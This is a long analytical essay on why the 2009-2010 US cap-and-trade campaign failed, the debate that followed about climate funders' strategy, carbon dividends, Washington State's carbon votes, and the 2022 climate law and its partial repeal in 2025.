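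ClimateWorks, the largest of the pooled funds, also had an outside evaluation, which it did not publish. Marc Gunther reports in *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2018) that the evaluation became public only when WikiLeaks released the hacked emails of John Podesta, a ClimateWorks board member. The evaluators called the effort both "brilliant" and "an epic failure". ClimateWorks did most of its work abroad, so they were not judging the American campaign alone.

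Gunther complained that hardly any climate funder had published an assessment of its work. He knew of only two exceptions, this leaked evaluation and the Rockefeller Family Fund's research. He missed Northrop and Bailey's review, but his complaint is still fair. Foundations had committed hundreds of millions of dollars to climate work, and a donor who wanted to learn from it in 2013 could find very little written by the people who had chosen the grants.

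### The case for funding the grassroots

The National Committee for Responsive Philanthropy (NCRP), which presses foundations to give more to disadvantaged people, published *Cultivating the Grassroots* by Sarah Hansen in February 2012. Hansen had run the Environmental Grantmakers Association for eight years and then consulted for foundations. She was also on the board of an organisation of low-income New Yorkers that does the kind of organising she recommends.

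NCRP examined the grants of 701 large foundations that gave a total of about $1.6 billion a year to environmental causes between 2007 and 2009. Only 15% of that money went to projects meant to benefit poor people, ethnic minorities or other marginalised groups, and 11% to work classed as "social justice". In 2009 environmental charities with budgets above $5 million made up just 2% of the field's organisations but received half of all its contributions and grants.

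Hansen asked funders to spend at least 20% of their grants on marginalised communities and at least 25% on grassroots advocacy, organising and civic engagement. Only 82 of the 701 foundations met the first target, and 28 met the second by NCRP's measure. Raising the overall share for grassroots work from 11% to 25% would have redirected more than $200 million a year.

But the 11% figure is a poor measure of organising. It counts grants for structural change on behalf of the worst-off, so it could leave out money for organising farmers or well-paid union members behind a carbon cap. Hansen also reports a survey of 196 foundations in which 74% of climate money went to advocacy, organising and public policy. That category is too broad, because it includes both a policy expert in Washington and an organiser in Kentucky. Neither figure measures how much money went into organising voters for a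 cap. The Chronicle of Philanthropy quotes Bartosiewicz and Miley as concluding from their own reporting that it was "very little".

Hansen's best argument is that organising tests a policy as well as promoting it. If campaigners had taken cap-and-trade to local groups before they wrote the bill, they would have heard the objections early and might have chosen a different policy. She does not claim that organisers could have won support for the same bill, and she accepts that supporters of the insider plan were not completely unreasonable in 2009.

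Hansen is less convincing about what organising had achieved. She argues that ten years and $10 billion of mostly top-down grants had produced no significant policy win since the 1980s. But Congress passed the acid-rain law in 1990, and its main designer was the Environmental Defense Fund, one of the large national groups she has in mind. Her own examples are mostly local, and in many of them residents stopped something, such as a coal plant or a waste incinerator. A carbon cap needed people to support a complicated federal law, which is much harder to organise.

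In her 2013 Grist reply to her critics, Skocpol complained that the whole debate had become partly an effort "to attract more funding to particular organizations". She mainly meant groups with large paid staffs, but the complaint also fits Hansen's report. The report sets out which communities should get money and how much, but does not identify which bill they should support or which senators they could influence. Skocpol wanted grassroots groups too, but as part of an alliance that could push a law through Congress.

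Bartosiewicz and Miley were more interested in how funders had treated the groups they already supported. Most of the money for cap-and-trade came from a few rich hedge-fund owners and from foundations based mainly in California. By their account, the donors' shared strategy drew advocacy groups into a "preordained mission" when the groups might have found better approaches of their own. The journalists had spoken to many of the people involved, but could not show what the groups would have done if they had been freer to choose.

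The two journalists also thought the groups' legal status had weakened them. Most were charities, which may not spend money for or against candidates, so they could not reward legislators who voted for the cap or punish those who didn't. The Environmental Defense Fund and the Natural Resources Defense Council each spent less than $900,000 on lobbying in 2009. In the two years before Obama took office, electric utilities and oil and gas companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying, while the environmental groups spent about $35 million. Nisbet's comparison of the two sides shows a far smaller gap because it also includes lobbying by companies that supported a cap.

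### The Harvard symposium

On 14 February 2013 the Scholars Strategy Network and Columbia's journalism school held a public discussion of both reports at Harvard. Many of the speakers' explanations matched their jobs. Mary Anne Hitt, who ran the Sierra Club's campaign to close coal plants, blamed the coal lobby. Gene Karpinski of the League of Conservation Voters thought the public supported action on climate change but did not consider it the top priority. Larry Schweiger, whose National Wildlife Federation had left USCAP in early 2009, said he had known in 2010 that the time was not right for a cap.

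Lee Wasserman, whose Rockefeller Family Fund had paid for both reports, thought environmentalists appealed to the intellect and had "too little heart and gut", according to Harvard Magazine. He was astonished that people would protest in the streets about insurance but not about the climate. He also funded state groups that promoted cap-and-dividend, which gave him a stake in the conclusion that the big national groups had lost touch with the public.

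Skocpol disagreed with him, even though he had commissioned her report. She thought environmentalists had plenty of passion. "The Tea Party is not built on passion," she said. She attributed its influence to its combination of national organisations and local groups, which could both press a Republican legislator, and she saw nothing comparable on the left. If she was right, funders who paid for more stirring messages would be repeating the mistake of Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection.

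Wasserman's later explanation was closer to hers. In 2018 he told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the large green groups had been victims of their own success. They had grown up when both parties supported clean air and water, so they hired scientists, lawyers and economists and never needed a political movement. Justin Guay, a climate programme officer at the Packard Foundation, which had helped to found ClimateWorks, told the same magazine that funders had been "too technocratic, too top down" and politically naive. His admission carries some weight because Packard was one of the main backers of the original plan, though such criticism was also fashionable by 2018.

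### Was there an outside campaign?

Eric Pooley wrote the most serious defence of the campaign in Grist, disclosing at the start that he now worked for the Environmental Defense Fund. He accepted that campaigners had failed to prepare for the Tea Party, but rejected Skocpol's description of USCAP as the whole strategy. He said campaigners had always meant to combine bargaining in Washington with pressure from outside, and had formed alliances with unions, religious groups, veterans and hunters. Those alliances turned out much weaker than USCAP, and he thought Skocpol was proposing to "shoot the horse that pulled hardest".

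Pooley is right that an outside campaign existed. Clean Energy Works had organisers in 28 states, and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund had been paying for new allies since 2005. Skocpol described Clean Energy Works in her report. She and Pooley disagree mainly about whether any of this was more than a late addition to the insiders' plan.

Mike Tidwell, who directed the Chesapeake Climate Action Network, described the cap-and-trade campaign in Maryland and Virginia as "mostly inch-deep and cookie-cutter" in Grist. He had seen online petitions and quick letters for health experts or business leaders to sign, though he gave some credit to the Sierra Club and 1Sky. Bartosiewicz and Miley found that the campaign aimed at the Senate had started too late.

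Pooley blamed a lack of time, arguing that the opportunity opened by the 2008 election was too brief for anyone to build a grassroots movement. But USCAP launched in January 2007, a few months before Atlantic Philanthropies gave out its first planning grants for health reform. Climate funders had about as long to prepare as health funders did, but they spent the time differently.

Pooley's other explanation is better. He had travelled around the states and thought conditions there "simply weren't ripe" for organising on climate change. Climate activists had worked hard to organise there, with little success. If he is right, money for organisers might have bought no more than the advertising did. But that would mean the plan depended on outside pressure that Pooley thinks nobody could have built in time, which looks more like a fault in the strategy than in its execution. He could still argue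 that a long shot was worth taking, since such openings are rare in American politics.

Pooley also concedes that many groups with strong local networks stayed out because the bill's contents did not excite them, which he treats as bad luck. But those contents owed a great deal to the bargain inside USCAP, so the insider negotiations had weakened the grassroots campaign. Tidwell says that several national funding programmes meant to build support around the country explicitly excluded state groups like his. He does not name the programmes, and his own organisation could have used the money.

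Pooley's claim that the big oil companies sat out the fight in the House and joined in only in the summer of 2009 looks wrong. Northrop and Bailey report that the oil, gas and coal industries spent $44.5 million on lobbying in the first three months of that year, after raising their budgets by half. Some of that lobbying was on other subjects, and Pooley may have meant public campaigning, but the industry was active in Washington while the House wrote its bill.

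### Could Obama have saved the bill?

Joseph Romm, who had campaigned for cap-and-trade on his blog at the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, blamed the bill's defeat in large part on Obama's lack of leadership. According to Skocpol's account in Grist, Romm argued that the bill had 51 votes in the Senate and that Obama could have forced Congress to pass it through budget reconciliation, which avoids a filibuster. Romm dismissed Skocpol's report as a 145-page opinion piece that no other scholars had reviewed, which she found an odd complaint from a blogger.

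His count is not absurd, since perhaps 54 members of the Democratic bloc were available. But after Skocpol's report came out, someone who had worked on the legislation told her that more than two dozen Democrats had voted with Republicans in April 2009 to rule out reconciliation for climate bills. Obama would have had to persuade many of them to reverse that vote, and she saw no evidence that he could have.

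The vote also weakens her comparison with health reform, which passed with the help of reconciliation. She wrote that many Democrats from the Midwest and elsewhere wanted the protection of the 60-vote rule, and that pressure from voters in their own states was the key to changing their position. She may be right about future campaigns, but in this one organisers would have had to change a great many minds by April 2009.

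Pooley's argument about Obama was subtler than Romm's. He thought only the president could have opened the bargaining to public view and explained it to the country, but also that the climate bill suffered from the wider backlash against Obama, which health reform had helped provoke. The timing fits, since protesters attacked both measures at the same meetings in August 2009. But some of that anger was about the carbon cap itself, and if Obama had explained the cap more often, he might also have tied it more closely to himself.

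Roberts sided with Skocpol. He thought environmentalists had wasted a great deal of energy on what Obama said or felt, when Congress was making the decisions that mattered. "He could not have changed the outcome," Roberts wrote, which is much too confident for a counterfactual claim. Bartosiewicz and Miley made the more careful point that campaigners had counted on the administration to fight hard for the bill, and it didn't. This criticism of the campaigners' planning holds whether or not Obama could have found the votes.

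### Did chance decide it?

Roberts agreed with most of Skocpol's account. He thought campaigners had mistaken polls for organised supporters, failed to fight back in the summer of 2009, and noticed far too late how radical the Republican Party had become. But he doubted that the result proved as much as she thought. He believed the bill would have passed if the filibuster had not applied or if the recession had come at another time, and that everyone would then have praised USCAP for its shrewdness.

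He has a point about hindsight. A single defeat or victory is weak evidence about the quality of a plan. Health reform passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes, and if one senator had changed sides, scholars might have written reports on HCAN's mistakes.

His examples are less persuasive. Everyone knew about the filibuster from the start, and it had already stopped the climate bill of 2008, so a plan that could work only without it did not fail through bad luck. A stronger economy would have helped, but public concern about climate change had started to fall before the financial crisis, and Republican leaders were determined to deny Obama any victory.

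Skocpol thought it was dangerous to call 2010 a near miss. Pooley had remarked that a loss can come from poor execution as well as from a bad game plan, and Skocpol feared that campaigners who believed him would make a few small changes and try the same thing again. She replied that USCAP had a bad game plan, and "not just a few dropped passes in the fourth quarter". Her worry would be a reason for caution even if the bill had been close, so the vote count is better evidence for her view that it was not.

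The same count limits what she can claim for organising. In These Times, a left-wing magazine that reviewed the debate, doubted that a more energetic movement could have won in 2010, given the filibuster. Bill McKibben was more hopeful. As a co-founder of 350.org, which organises climate protests, he had more reason than most to believe a movement could have changed the result, but he said only that it "might have been different" if the Washington groups had been able to call on a real movement.

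### A price that voters could not see

Tidwell agreed that Obama and the economy had mattered, but he thought the bill itself was the main problem. When organisers sought support for it, most people could not understand it and saw no direct benefit. So many industries expected compensation that by the end, he wrote, even Campbell Soup wanted free permits, because making tin cans takes energy.

In the autumn of 2008 his group had begun to promote cap-and-dividend instead. He called the response one of the most astonishing things he had seen as an organiser, because people who usually turned out only to stop something wanted to attend rallies and phone Congress. His group persuaded Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat in the House leadership, to introduce a cap-and-dividend bill on 1 April 2009, a day after Waxman and Markey released theirs.

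Tidwell and Pooley had both worked in the field and seen organisers fail to win people over. Pooley concluded that the public wasn't ready, and Tidwell that organisers were offering the wrong bill. Tidwell had been promoting the alternative for four years, and his evidence comes from his own supporters and his group's meetings, where enthusiasm is to be expected. Opponents had not yet spent any money attacking the alternative, and having a prominent House sponsor was not enough for it to displace Waxman-Markey.

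The Carbon Tax Center thought campaigners had been dishonest in promising a cap on pollution while avoiding the fact that it worked by making energy more expensive. It argued that cap-and-trade was a hidden tax unless the government returned the revenue to the public, and that opponents needed only to point this out. The group wanted environmentalists to call openly for a steadily rising carbon tax with no exemptions, and to organise support for it.

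This argument has some merit, since opponents called the bill "cap-and-tax" anyway and its supporters were blamed for a tax without being credited for candour. But an explicit carbon price might have been even less popular. Hansen writes that Americans preferred a carbon tax to cap-and-trade by two to one, though her source for the poll is a *Rolling Stone* article about Goldman Sachs. A tax doesn't prevent bargaining over exemptions either, which, as Skocpol had noted, is how the energy tax of 1993 failed.

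Skocpol thought the climate movement was "tone-deaf" about costs. At a Harvard event, an advocate of higher carbon prices had said that the increase would add only $25 a month to electricity bills. Skocpol answered that most families would find this far too much, because their real wages had not risen for decades. She concluded that any carbon price must come with a rebate large enough for everyone to notice. She pointed to a new carbon-tax bill from Senators Barbara Boxer and Bernie Sanders, which included modest monthly rebates. News reports mentioned the bill's taxes and clean-energy spending but left out the rebates.

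### What Skocpol conceded

Skocpol replied in Grist about two months after her report came out. She complained that a Guardian headline had made the report sound like an attack on environmental groups, when the problem she had named was Republican extremism. The headline did leave that out, but the report also spent many pages on USCAP's errors, which was likely to upset the people who had made them.

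She softened her position on regulation. In her report, as quoted by the Carbon Tax Center, she called it a fantasy that the Environmental Protection Agency could act freely without Congress, and predicted that Republicans would probably block or undercut even bold rules. But in Grist she wrote that there was good evidence such rules could reduce emissions, especially while cheap natural gas was replacing coal. She added that the groups that had always preferred regulation to a weak cap might be "proven correct in this period".

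She also became friendlier to a carbon tax. In her report, she had called including one in a budget deal the latest "quixotic" attempt at an insider bargain, which frustrated the Carbon Tax Center. She now thought a simple tax might be the best approach, if 75% to 80% of the revenue went back to citizens in annual cheques. She still objected to passing a tax through a quiet deal in Washington, so this was less of a reversal than it seems.

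She still believed organised support was necessary. A second USCAP would fail, she wrote, and so would expert reports and occasional rallies of committed environmentalists. The next campaign needed unions, churches, women's organisations and community groups, and she saw few signs that anyone was bringing them together. She also wanted these groups to help design the law, because she expected another defeat if a few large organisations wrote the bill and then invited everyone else to support it.

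Other participants thought smaller measures could prepare the way for a larger law. Eric Biber, a law professor at Berkeley, argued that modest or piecemeal legislation can make later victories easier. In These Times reported that even without a national cap, American emissions had been falling at about the rate forecasters had expected under cap-and-trade. It also reported that Resources for the Future, a research institute, partly credited state and local policies for the decline.

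## Climate funders and climate law after the defeat, 2011 to 2026

Skocpol gave her advice in 2013, and enough has happened since to check whether funders paid for organising, voters liked a carbon dividend and broad coalitions won. Congress made its next serious attempt at climate legislation in 2021, and in August 2022 it passed a law very different from cap-and-trade.

### Where the grants went from 2011 to 2015

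Matthew Nisbet, who had added up the cap-and-trade grants, did the same for the five years after the defeat. *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* (Nisbet 2018) covers 2,502 grants, worth $556.7 million, from 19 foundations for climate and energy work in the United States. Eight of the 19 had sponsored or followed the 2007 plan. Nisbet sorted each grant by its main purpose.

| Purpose, 2011 to 2015 | Amount | Share |
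|---|---|---|
| Communication, media and mobilisation | $151.5 million | 27.2% |
| Renewable energy and efficiency | $140.3 million | 25.2% |
| Climate policy and adaptation | $91.4 million | 16.4% |
| Farming, land use and ecosystems | $72.6 million | 13.0% |
| Limits on fossil fuels | $69.4 million | 12.5% |
| Transport | $21.0 million | 3.8% |
| Other low-carbon technology | $10.5 million | 1.9% |

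The foundations almost stopped funding work on carbon pricing after 2010. Nine foundations gave about $39 million to support cap-and-trade in the three years to 2010. Over the next five years, the 19 foundations gave about $740,000 to promote a cap or a carbon tax, and slightly less for research on the subject.

Most of the large first category paid for advertising, public education, journalism and similar work, so it is less of the shift that Skocpol wanted than it appears. Grants for mobilising and organising people directly came to about $43.5 million, or 8% of the total. That is less than HCAN raised to pass one law, and it covered five years of work on global warming, renewable energy, fracking and the oil industry.

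Most of the money for mobilisation also went to familiar organisations. The MacArthur Foundation gave $10 million to the Nature Conservancy, a former member of USCAP, to mobilise voters. Hewlett and the Energy Foundation gave about $16 million to the Partnership Project, which runs joint campaigns for the big environmental groups. Those two recipients got about 60% of the mobilisation money. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection, whose advertising Skocpol had criticised, received $20 million from a single funder and was the second-largest recipient in the study.

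She had said the next campaign would need unions and churches as allies. Grants for engaging labour and religious groups came to about $6.9 million, or 1.2% of the total.

About a third of the money, $181 million, went to work in particular states or regions. Nearly half of that went to the West Coast and the Northeast, where most senators already supported climate legislation. The Midwest received $43.8 million and the Southeast $25.7 million. Some of the Midwestern money was well targeted, such as the $3.3 million that the McKnight Foundation gave to RE-AMP, a network of more than 150 groups that campaigned against coal plants and for renewable energy.

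Nisbet concludes that funders responded to calls for new directions, while the largest kept to their old plan for technology and policy. His sample may overstate the response, because he included eight of the foundations for their unusual focus or approach, such as opposing fracking or helping poor neighbourhoods. On the other hand, he had ClimateWorks' grants for only two of the five years, and a general grant to a group that does some organising would not appear as money for organising.

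Giving was concentrated. His own figures show that 20 organisations received $230.4 million, or 41% of the money, though he writes that they received more than half.

Local organising had its clearest success against coal. Michael Bloomberg's foundation and MacArthur gave $35 million to the Sierra Club, which worked with local groups to close coal-fired power plants. Plants closed, but cheap gas from fracking had already made many of them uncompetitive, so organisers deserve only part of the credit. Local environmental groups had also been winning this kind of fight for years.

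Nisbet had doubts about the outside strategy itself. He thought the campaigns against fracking and the Keystone XL oil pipeline had probably deepened the division between the parties, because they gave Republicans something to rally against and split Democrats. Separately from the foundations, the investor Tom Steyer spent about $150 million over successive elections to turn out climate voters for Democrats. In 2016 Donald Trump won the presidency and Republicans kept Congress. That is a poor result for $150 million, though one donor's spending is a small part of any national election.

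### What funders have paid for since

Climate giving then grew quickly. At a summit in 2018, 29 large foundations pledged $4 billion over five years, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Sciences, Publics, Politics*. *Funding trends 2024*, a survey for ClimateWorks (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), estimated that foundations worldwide gave $1.7 billion to reduce emissions in 2019 and $4.8 billion in 2023. Of the money it tracked over those five years, $5.2 billion was for work in the United States. That is about $1 billion a year, roughly nine times the yearly rate in Nisbet's study, though ClimateWorks counts many more funders.

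The largest category of American funding was "public engagement", at about $205 million a year, or a little under a fifth of the total. Esmaeili and colleagues define it to include grassroots mobilisation, strategic communications and building public will, so the figures mix organising with advertising. In Nisbet's data, direct mobilisation made up 29% of the comparable category. If that proportion still held, funders were spending about $60 million a year on organising, but nobody has published the data needed to check this.

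Accounts differ on how far climate funders have shifted toward local organising. Inside Philanthropy's *With Federal Climate Action Back on the Table, How Will Funders Respond?* (2020) says the main backers of cap-and-trade had put more money into it since 2009, but its examples are small, such as a $100,000 ClimateWorks grant. Bineshi Albert of the Climate Justice Alliance, a coalition of 89 groups that want more of the money themselves, says in the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charitable Giving to Fight Climate Change Now Tops at Least $7.5 Billion* that the overwhelming majority still goes to big green groups, academics and think tanks.

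*Now More Than Ever, Philanthropy Must Back the Groups Fighting Corporate Power*, a Common Dreams article by a funder of local groups, makes a similar complaint. For many of the organisations that the Climate and Clean Energy Equity Fund supports, its grant was their first climate grant. The article also describes how a local group called CURE helped defeat Amazon's plan to install 250 diesel generators in Becker, Minnesota, without an environmental review. CURE already had staff who understood the state's utilities commission because donors had paid for them years earlier.

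At least one fund tried to broaden the coalition to the right. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) quotes press coverage of the fund's manager, Johannes Ackva, who had argued before Trump's second election for supporting "eco-right" groups, conservatives who want climate action. The fund put $40 million into climate work of all kinds in 2025. In Nisbet's period, grants for engaging conservatives totaled only about $2 million over five years.

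Foundation giving to climate mitigation has held up better than one might expect under a hostile government. Menon and Dooley (2026), in *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*, put it at $6 billion worldwide in 2024, with early signs that it held steady or rose in 2025. They give no separate figure for the United States.

So funders moved their money away from carbon pricing quickly and thoroughly. They moved some of it to organising, but the public figures can't show how much, and foundations never made a bet comparable to Atlantic's on HCAN. Funders did not follow Skocpol's advice in full, so that can't be the reason for whatever climate policy achieved after 2010.

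### Would voters have liked a dividend?

Skocpol hoped that cap-and-dividend would attract people who had been indifferent to cap-and-trade. The main model was the CLEAR Act, the Cantwell-Collins bill of December 2009. It would have capped carbon where it enters the economy, at the mine, the well or the port. Fuel companies would have passed the cost of their permits on to customers. Three quarters of the revenue would have gone back to residents, and the rest would have paid for clean energy and related purposes.

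Suppose permits sell for $20 a ton and the cap covers 5 billion tons. The auctions raise $100 billion, of which $75 billion goes to 310 million people, or about $242 each. If fuel companies pass on the whole cost, people pay $20 for each ton of emissions they are responsible for. Someone responsible for 12 tons pays $240 and comes out $2 ahead, while anyone responsible for more than about 12.1 tons loses money.

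But average emissions in this example are about 16 tons a person, so the average person pays $323 in higher prices, gets $242 back and loses $81. A majority might still gain, because people who have big houses and fly a lot pull the average up. A majority would be much more likely to gain if the government returned all the revenue, because the payment would then be $323 and the break-even point about 16 tons.

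Congress never voted on the CLEAR Act, but Switzerland introduced a similar policy, a carbon tax with a rebate, in 2008. Canada followed in 2019, in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. It returned the money to the province it came from, and about 80% of households received more than they paid.

In a 2022 paper, the political scientist Matto Mildenberger and three colleagues tested whether these payments had won support for carbon pricing. They surveyed the same Canadians five times between February 2019 and May 2020, before and after the first rebates arrived. In Ontario, support ended within two percentage points of where it had started. In Saskatchewan, it rose by five points, to 32%. Supporters of the governing Liberals stayed in favour and most Conservatives stayed opposed, whether or not they lived in a province with rebates.

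Many people had not noticed the rebates. Just after the payments arrived, only 55% of respondents in Ontario knew they had received one, compared with 75% in Saskatchewan. Saskatchewan respondents guessed on average that their household had received C$268, when the true average was C$444. In Switzerland, the rebate arrives as a discount on health-insurance bills, worth about five francs a month in 2019. After more than ten years, 85% of the Swiss did not know they were receiving it.

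Telling people the true size of their rebate did not make them more favourable to the carbon tax. In the fourth Canadian survey, a random half of 605 respondents in the two rebate provinces saw a mock-up of their own tax return that showed the rebate. They raised their estimates of what they had received, but they also became more likely to think that the tax cost them more than they got back. This second change was concentrated among Conservatives. Perhaps a precise figure of C$217 looked small to people who overestimated what the tax cost them, an error the researchers did not try to correct.

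The same kind of experiment had slightly better results in Switzerland, where reminding people of the rebate modestly raised support for the existing tax, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The reminder had no detectable effect on support for a higher tax. In 2021, Swiss voters narrowly rejected a law that would have raised both the tax and the rebate.

These experiments measured the effect of telling people about a rebate and could not measure the effect of the rebate itself. Neither country was sending people cheques at the time. Smart Prosperity Institute (2022), commenting on the research, suggested that governments send cheques and noted that Ottawa already planned to make its payments more visible.

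From July 2022, Ottawa paid its carbon tax rebate every three months instead of crediting it on tax returns. By 2024 a family of four in Ontario was receiving a noticeable C$1,120 a year, but the payments didn't save the tax. The Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, repeatedly promised to "axe the tax" while food and housing prices were rising. The Liberals weakened their own case in 2023 by exempting home heating oil for three years, which helped Atlantic Canada most and gave everyone else a reason to ask for the same. On his first day in office in March 2025, the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April, and he won the election four weeks after the change took effect.

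Canada is a fairer test of Skocpol's idea than the surveys alone, because by the end the payments were large, regular and visible. Even so, the party that had created the policy ended the part that funded them. One can object that nobody had organised the millions of households that gained from the rebate to call their members of Parliament about it, and Skocpol never claimed that cheques could replace organisation. Her critics can reply that Carney kept the carbon price on Canadian industry, even though it pays households nothing and few voters have heard of it.

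### Two votes in Washington State

Washington State voted twice on carbon pricing within two years, and the sponsors of the two measures took almost opposite approaches. In 2016 the economist Yoram Bauman and a group of volunteers put forward Initiative 732, a proposal to tax carbon and use the revenue to cut other taxes. They hoped that a tax that did not enlarge government would appeal to both parties.

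Much of the left refused to support it. Unions, groups representing ethnic minorities and several environmental organisations wanted the revenue spent on clean energy and on the places pollution had harmed most, and they objected that Bauman's group had written the plan without them. State officials also estimated that the tax cuts would exceed the new revenue by nearly $800 million over six years, an estimate the sponsors disputed. A few Republican legislators endorsed the measure, but their party did not.

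The groups that had stayed out then wrote their own initiative. Initiative 1631, on the ballot in 2018, proposed a fee on carbon, with the revenue going to clean energy, forests, water and help for affected workers and communities. Its sponsors included the state labour federation, environmental groups, Native American tribes and organisations from minority neighbourhoods. It was very close to what Skocpol and Hansen had recommended, a policy that a broad coalition had designed before the campaign began.

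| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting price per ton | $15, then $25 after a year | $15, rising by $2 a year plus inflation |
| Use of the revenue | Lower sales tax, lower taxes on manufacturers, rebates for low-paid workers | Clean energy, forests and water, affected communities |
| Main supporters | Economists, volunteers, a few Republicans | Unions, tribes, environmental and minority groups |
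| Opponents' spending | Under $2 million | More than $30 million |
| Vote in favour | 41% | 43% |

The broad coalition gained less than three percentage points, though it faced more than fifteen times as much opposing money. Most of that money came from oil companies, which had largely ignored the first measure. The biggest contributor was BP, a former member of USCAP. But the coalition also raised far more than Bauman's volunteers had, and it was campaigning in a Democratic state in a good year for Democrats. On the same ballot, Maria Cantwell, the co-author of the CLEAR Act, won re-election to the Senate with 58%, so many of her voters must have rejected the carbon fee.

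The two measures differed in design, allies, opponents and year, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of a broad coalition. A referendum is also a poor test of the effect Skocpol had in mind, which was on legislators. A union member who has phoned the governor's office ten times gets one vote in a referendum, the same as a neighbour who has just seen an oil company's advertisement.

Later events fit her view better, with complications. In 2021 Democrats held both chambers of Washington's legislature and needed no Republican votes to pass a cap with auctioned allowances. The law spent the revenue on many of the same things as Initiative 1631, the 2018 measure. BP supported the bill this time, but Front and Centered, an alliance of minority groups that had helped write the initiative, opposed it because it relied on trading. So the law owed at least something to the kind of bargain with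 business that USCAP had sought.

In 2024 opponents put the law's repeal on the ballot and blamed it for expensive petrol. Voters kept the law by 62% to 38%, a larger margin than those by which they had rejected a carbon price in 2016 and 2018. By then the state had spent auction money on buses, ferries and energy bills, and a wide alliance of tribes, unions, businesses and health groups campaigned to protect the law. The defenders also had the advantage that voters who are unsure about a ballot measure tend to vote no, which had counted against supporters of a carbon price in the two earlier votes.

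### How Congress passed a climate law in 2022

By 2020 most Democrats in Congress had given up on pricing carbon. The Sunrise Movement, a group of young activists founded in 2017, had helped shift the debate towards public investment. In November 2018 its members occupied Nancy Pelosi's office to demand a Green New Deal, an investment programme that would cut emissions and create jobs. Unions and environmental groups had been working towards something similar, though less sweeping, through the BlueGreen Alliance. When Joe Biden won the Democratic nomination in 2020, he put one of Sunrise's founders on a panel that advised on his climate plan. He then proposed spending $2 trillion on the plan.

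The Democrats won the presidency and the House, and two run-offs in Georgia in January 2021 gave them 50 of the 100 senators. With the vice-president's casting vote, they could pass a bill through budget reconciliation, which the Senate had ruled out for the carbon cap of 2009. The procedure suits taxes and spending much better than regulation, so it pushed them further towards subsidies. It also meant they needed no Republican votes but could not lose a single Democratic one.

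Joe Manchin of West Virginia was the hardest Democrat to win over. He was first elected to the Senate in November 2010 after running a television advertisement in which he fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill. In October 2021 he forced his party to drop a plan that would have paid utilities for adding clean power and fined those that didn't. That December, citing inflation and the national debt, he rejected the whole package, which the House had already passed.

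The next day the United Mine Workers, the union of West Virginia's coal miners, publicly asked him to reconsider. The bill would have secured money for miners with black lung disease and encouraged manufacturers to build factories in coalfields. The union was an organised constituency pressing a senator at home, and the climate campaign had nothing like it in West Virginia in 2009.

Manchin agreed to a bill seven months later, after private talks with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate. They announced their deal on 27 July 2022. Manchin got guaranteed sales of oil and gas leases on federal land and in federal waters, a promise of help for a gas pipeline through West Virginia, strict rules on where electric cars and their batteries came from, and a smaller bill that reduced the deficit. The deal also included the black lung money for miners. The Senate passed the Inflation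 Reduction Act on 7 August by 51 to 50, and the House passed it by 220 to 207, with no Republican votes in either chamber.

The law put roughly $370 billion into clean energy, mostly through tax credits. Companies that built wind farms, battery factories or carbon-capture plants could subtract part of the cost from their taxes, as could families that bought electric cars or installed rooftop solar panels. For most large projects, the credit was five times as large if the builder paid union-level wages and trained apprentices. Projects in former coal towns received extra credits. The law charged almost nobody for emissions, apart from a fee on methane leaks from oil and gas operations.

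Economists generally regard subsidies as a more expensive way to cut emissions than a carbon price, because subsidies do little to discourage fossil fuel use and pay some firms for things they would have done anyway. But politicians care about the order of costs and benefits. A carbon cap imposes costs before it brings benefits, whereas a tax credit brings a factory first and its cost is hard to notice within the federal budget.

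The law's passage broadly supports Skocpol's case for an inside-outside strategy. Activists and unions changed what the Democratic Party wanted, and a bargain among insiders secured the last vote. Sunrise said the compromise fell short but still urged Congress to pass it, much as HCAN had done after losing the public option. But the activists' influence is clearer in 2019 and 2020, when Democrats were choosing a programme, than in July 2022, when the outcome depended on what Manchin would accept. The miners' union may have helped keep him negotiating, though he has always given other reasons.

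The Inflation Reduction Act also passed without most of what she had thought necessary. It included no dividend, and there was no national network with HCAN's reach. It would have fallen ten votes short under the 60-vote rule that stopped the 2010 bill.

### The partial repeal of 2025

When one party passes a law by a simple majority, the other can later repeal it the same way. Trump returned to office in January 2025 with Republican majorities in both chambers. Republicans wanted to extend his earlier tax cuts and needed money to pay for them. They used the same procedure the Democrats had used, and the Senate passed their budget bill on 1 July by the same margin, 51 to 50. Trump signed it on 4 July.

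The 2025 budget law ended the tax credits for buying electric cars on 30 September 2025 and the credits for rooftop solar panels and most home energy improvements at the end of that year. Developers of wind and solar farms had to begin construction by 4 July 2026 or finish by the end of 2027 to receive tax credits. Congress also cancelled the unspent part of a $27 billion fund for local clean-energy projects and postponed the methane fee until 2034.

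Congress kept other credits, including those for existing nuclear plants and carbon capture. Companies that build new nuclear reactors, geothermal plants or large batteries can still claim the full credit if they start work by 2033. Makers of batteries and solar components kept most of their subsidy, but with new restrictions on Chinese suppliers. Congress also extended the biofuel producers' credit by two years.

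Supporters of the 2022 law had hoped that investment would protect it. Most of the new factories were in Republican districts, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans signed a letter defending the energy credits. Nearly all of them then voted for the bill that cut those credits. Senators won somewhat larger concessions. Lisa Murkowski of Alaska joined Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst of Iowa, which gets most of its electricity from wind, in persuading their colleagues to drop a proposed tax on wind and solar projects and to give developers the extra year to start building.

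Political scientists have long argued that a law lasts if it creates groups who benefit from it and will fight for it. The events of 2025 support a weak version of this. Buyers of electric cars, who were numerous, scattered and often Democrats, lost their credit within three months. Credits survived for nuclear operators, ethanol producers and battery manufacturers, which were few, well organised and on good terms with Republicans. But Republicans had liked nuclear power and ethanol for decades before 2022, so it is hard to tell how much the lobbying added. Wind and solar companies also lost most of their credits, even though they were organised and had invested heavily in Republican states.

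The defenders who succeeded were also mostly companies and trade associations, far more like the corporate half of USCAP than like HCAN. The unions had won wage rules in the 2022 law, but many of the jobs were in factories that had not opened yet, so the workers who might have lobbied Congress to protect those jobs had not been hired. Three years was probably too short for the law to gain enough defenders. Social Security pensions and Medicare, the health programme for older people, have had several decades.

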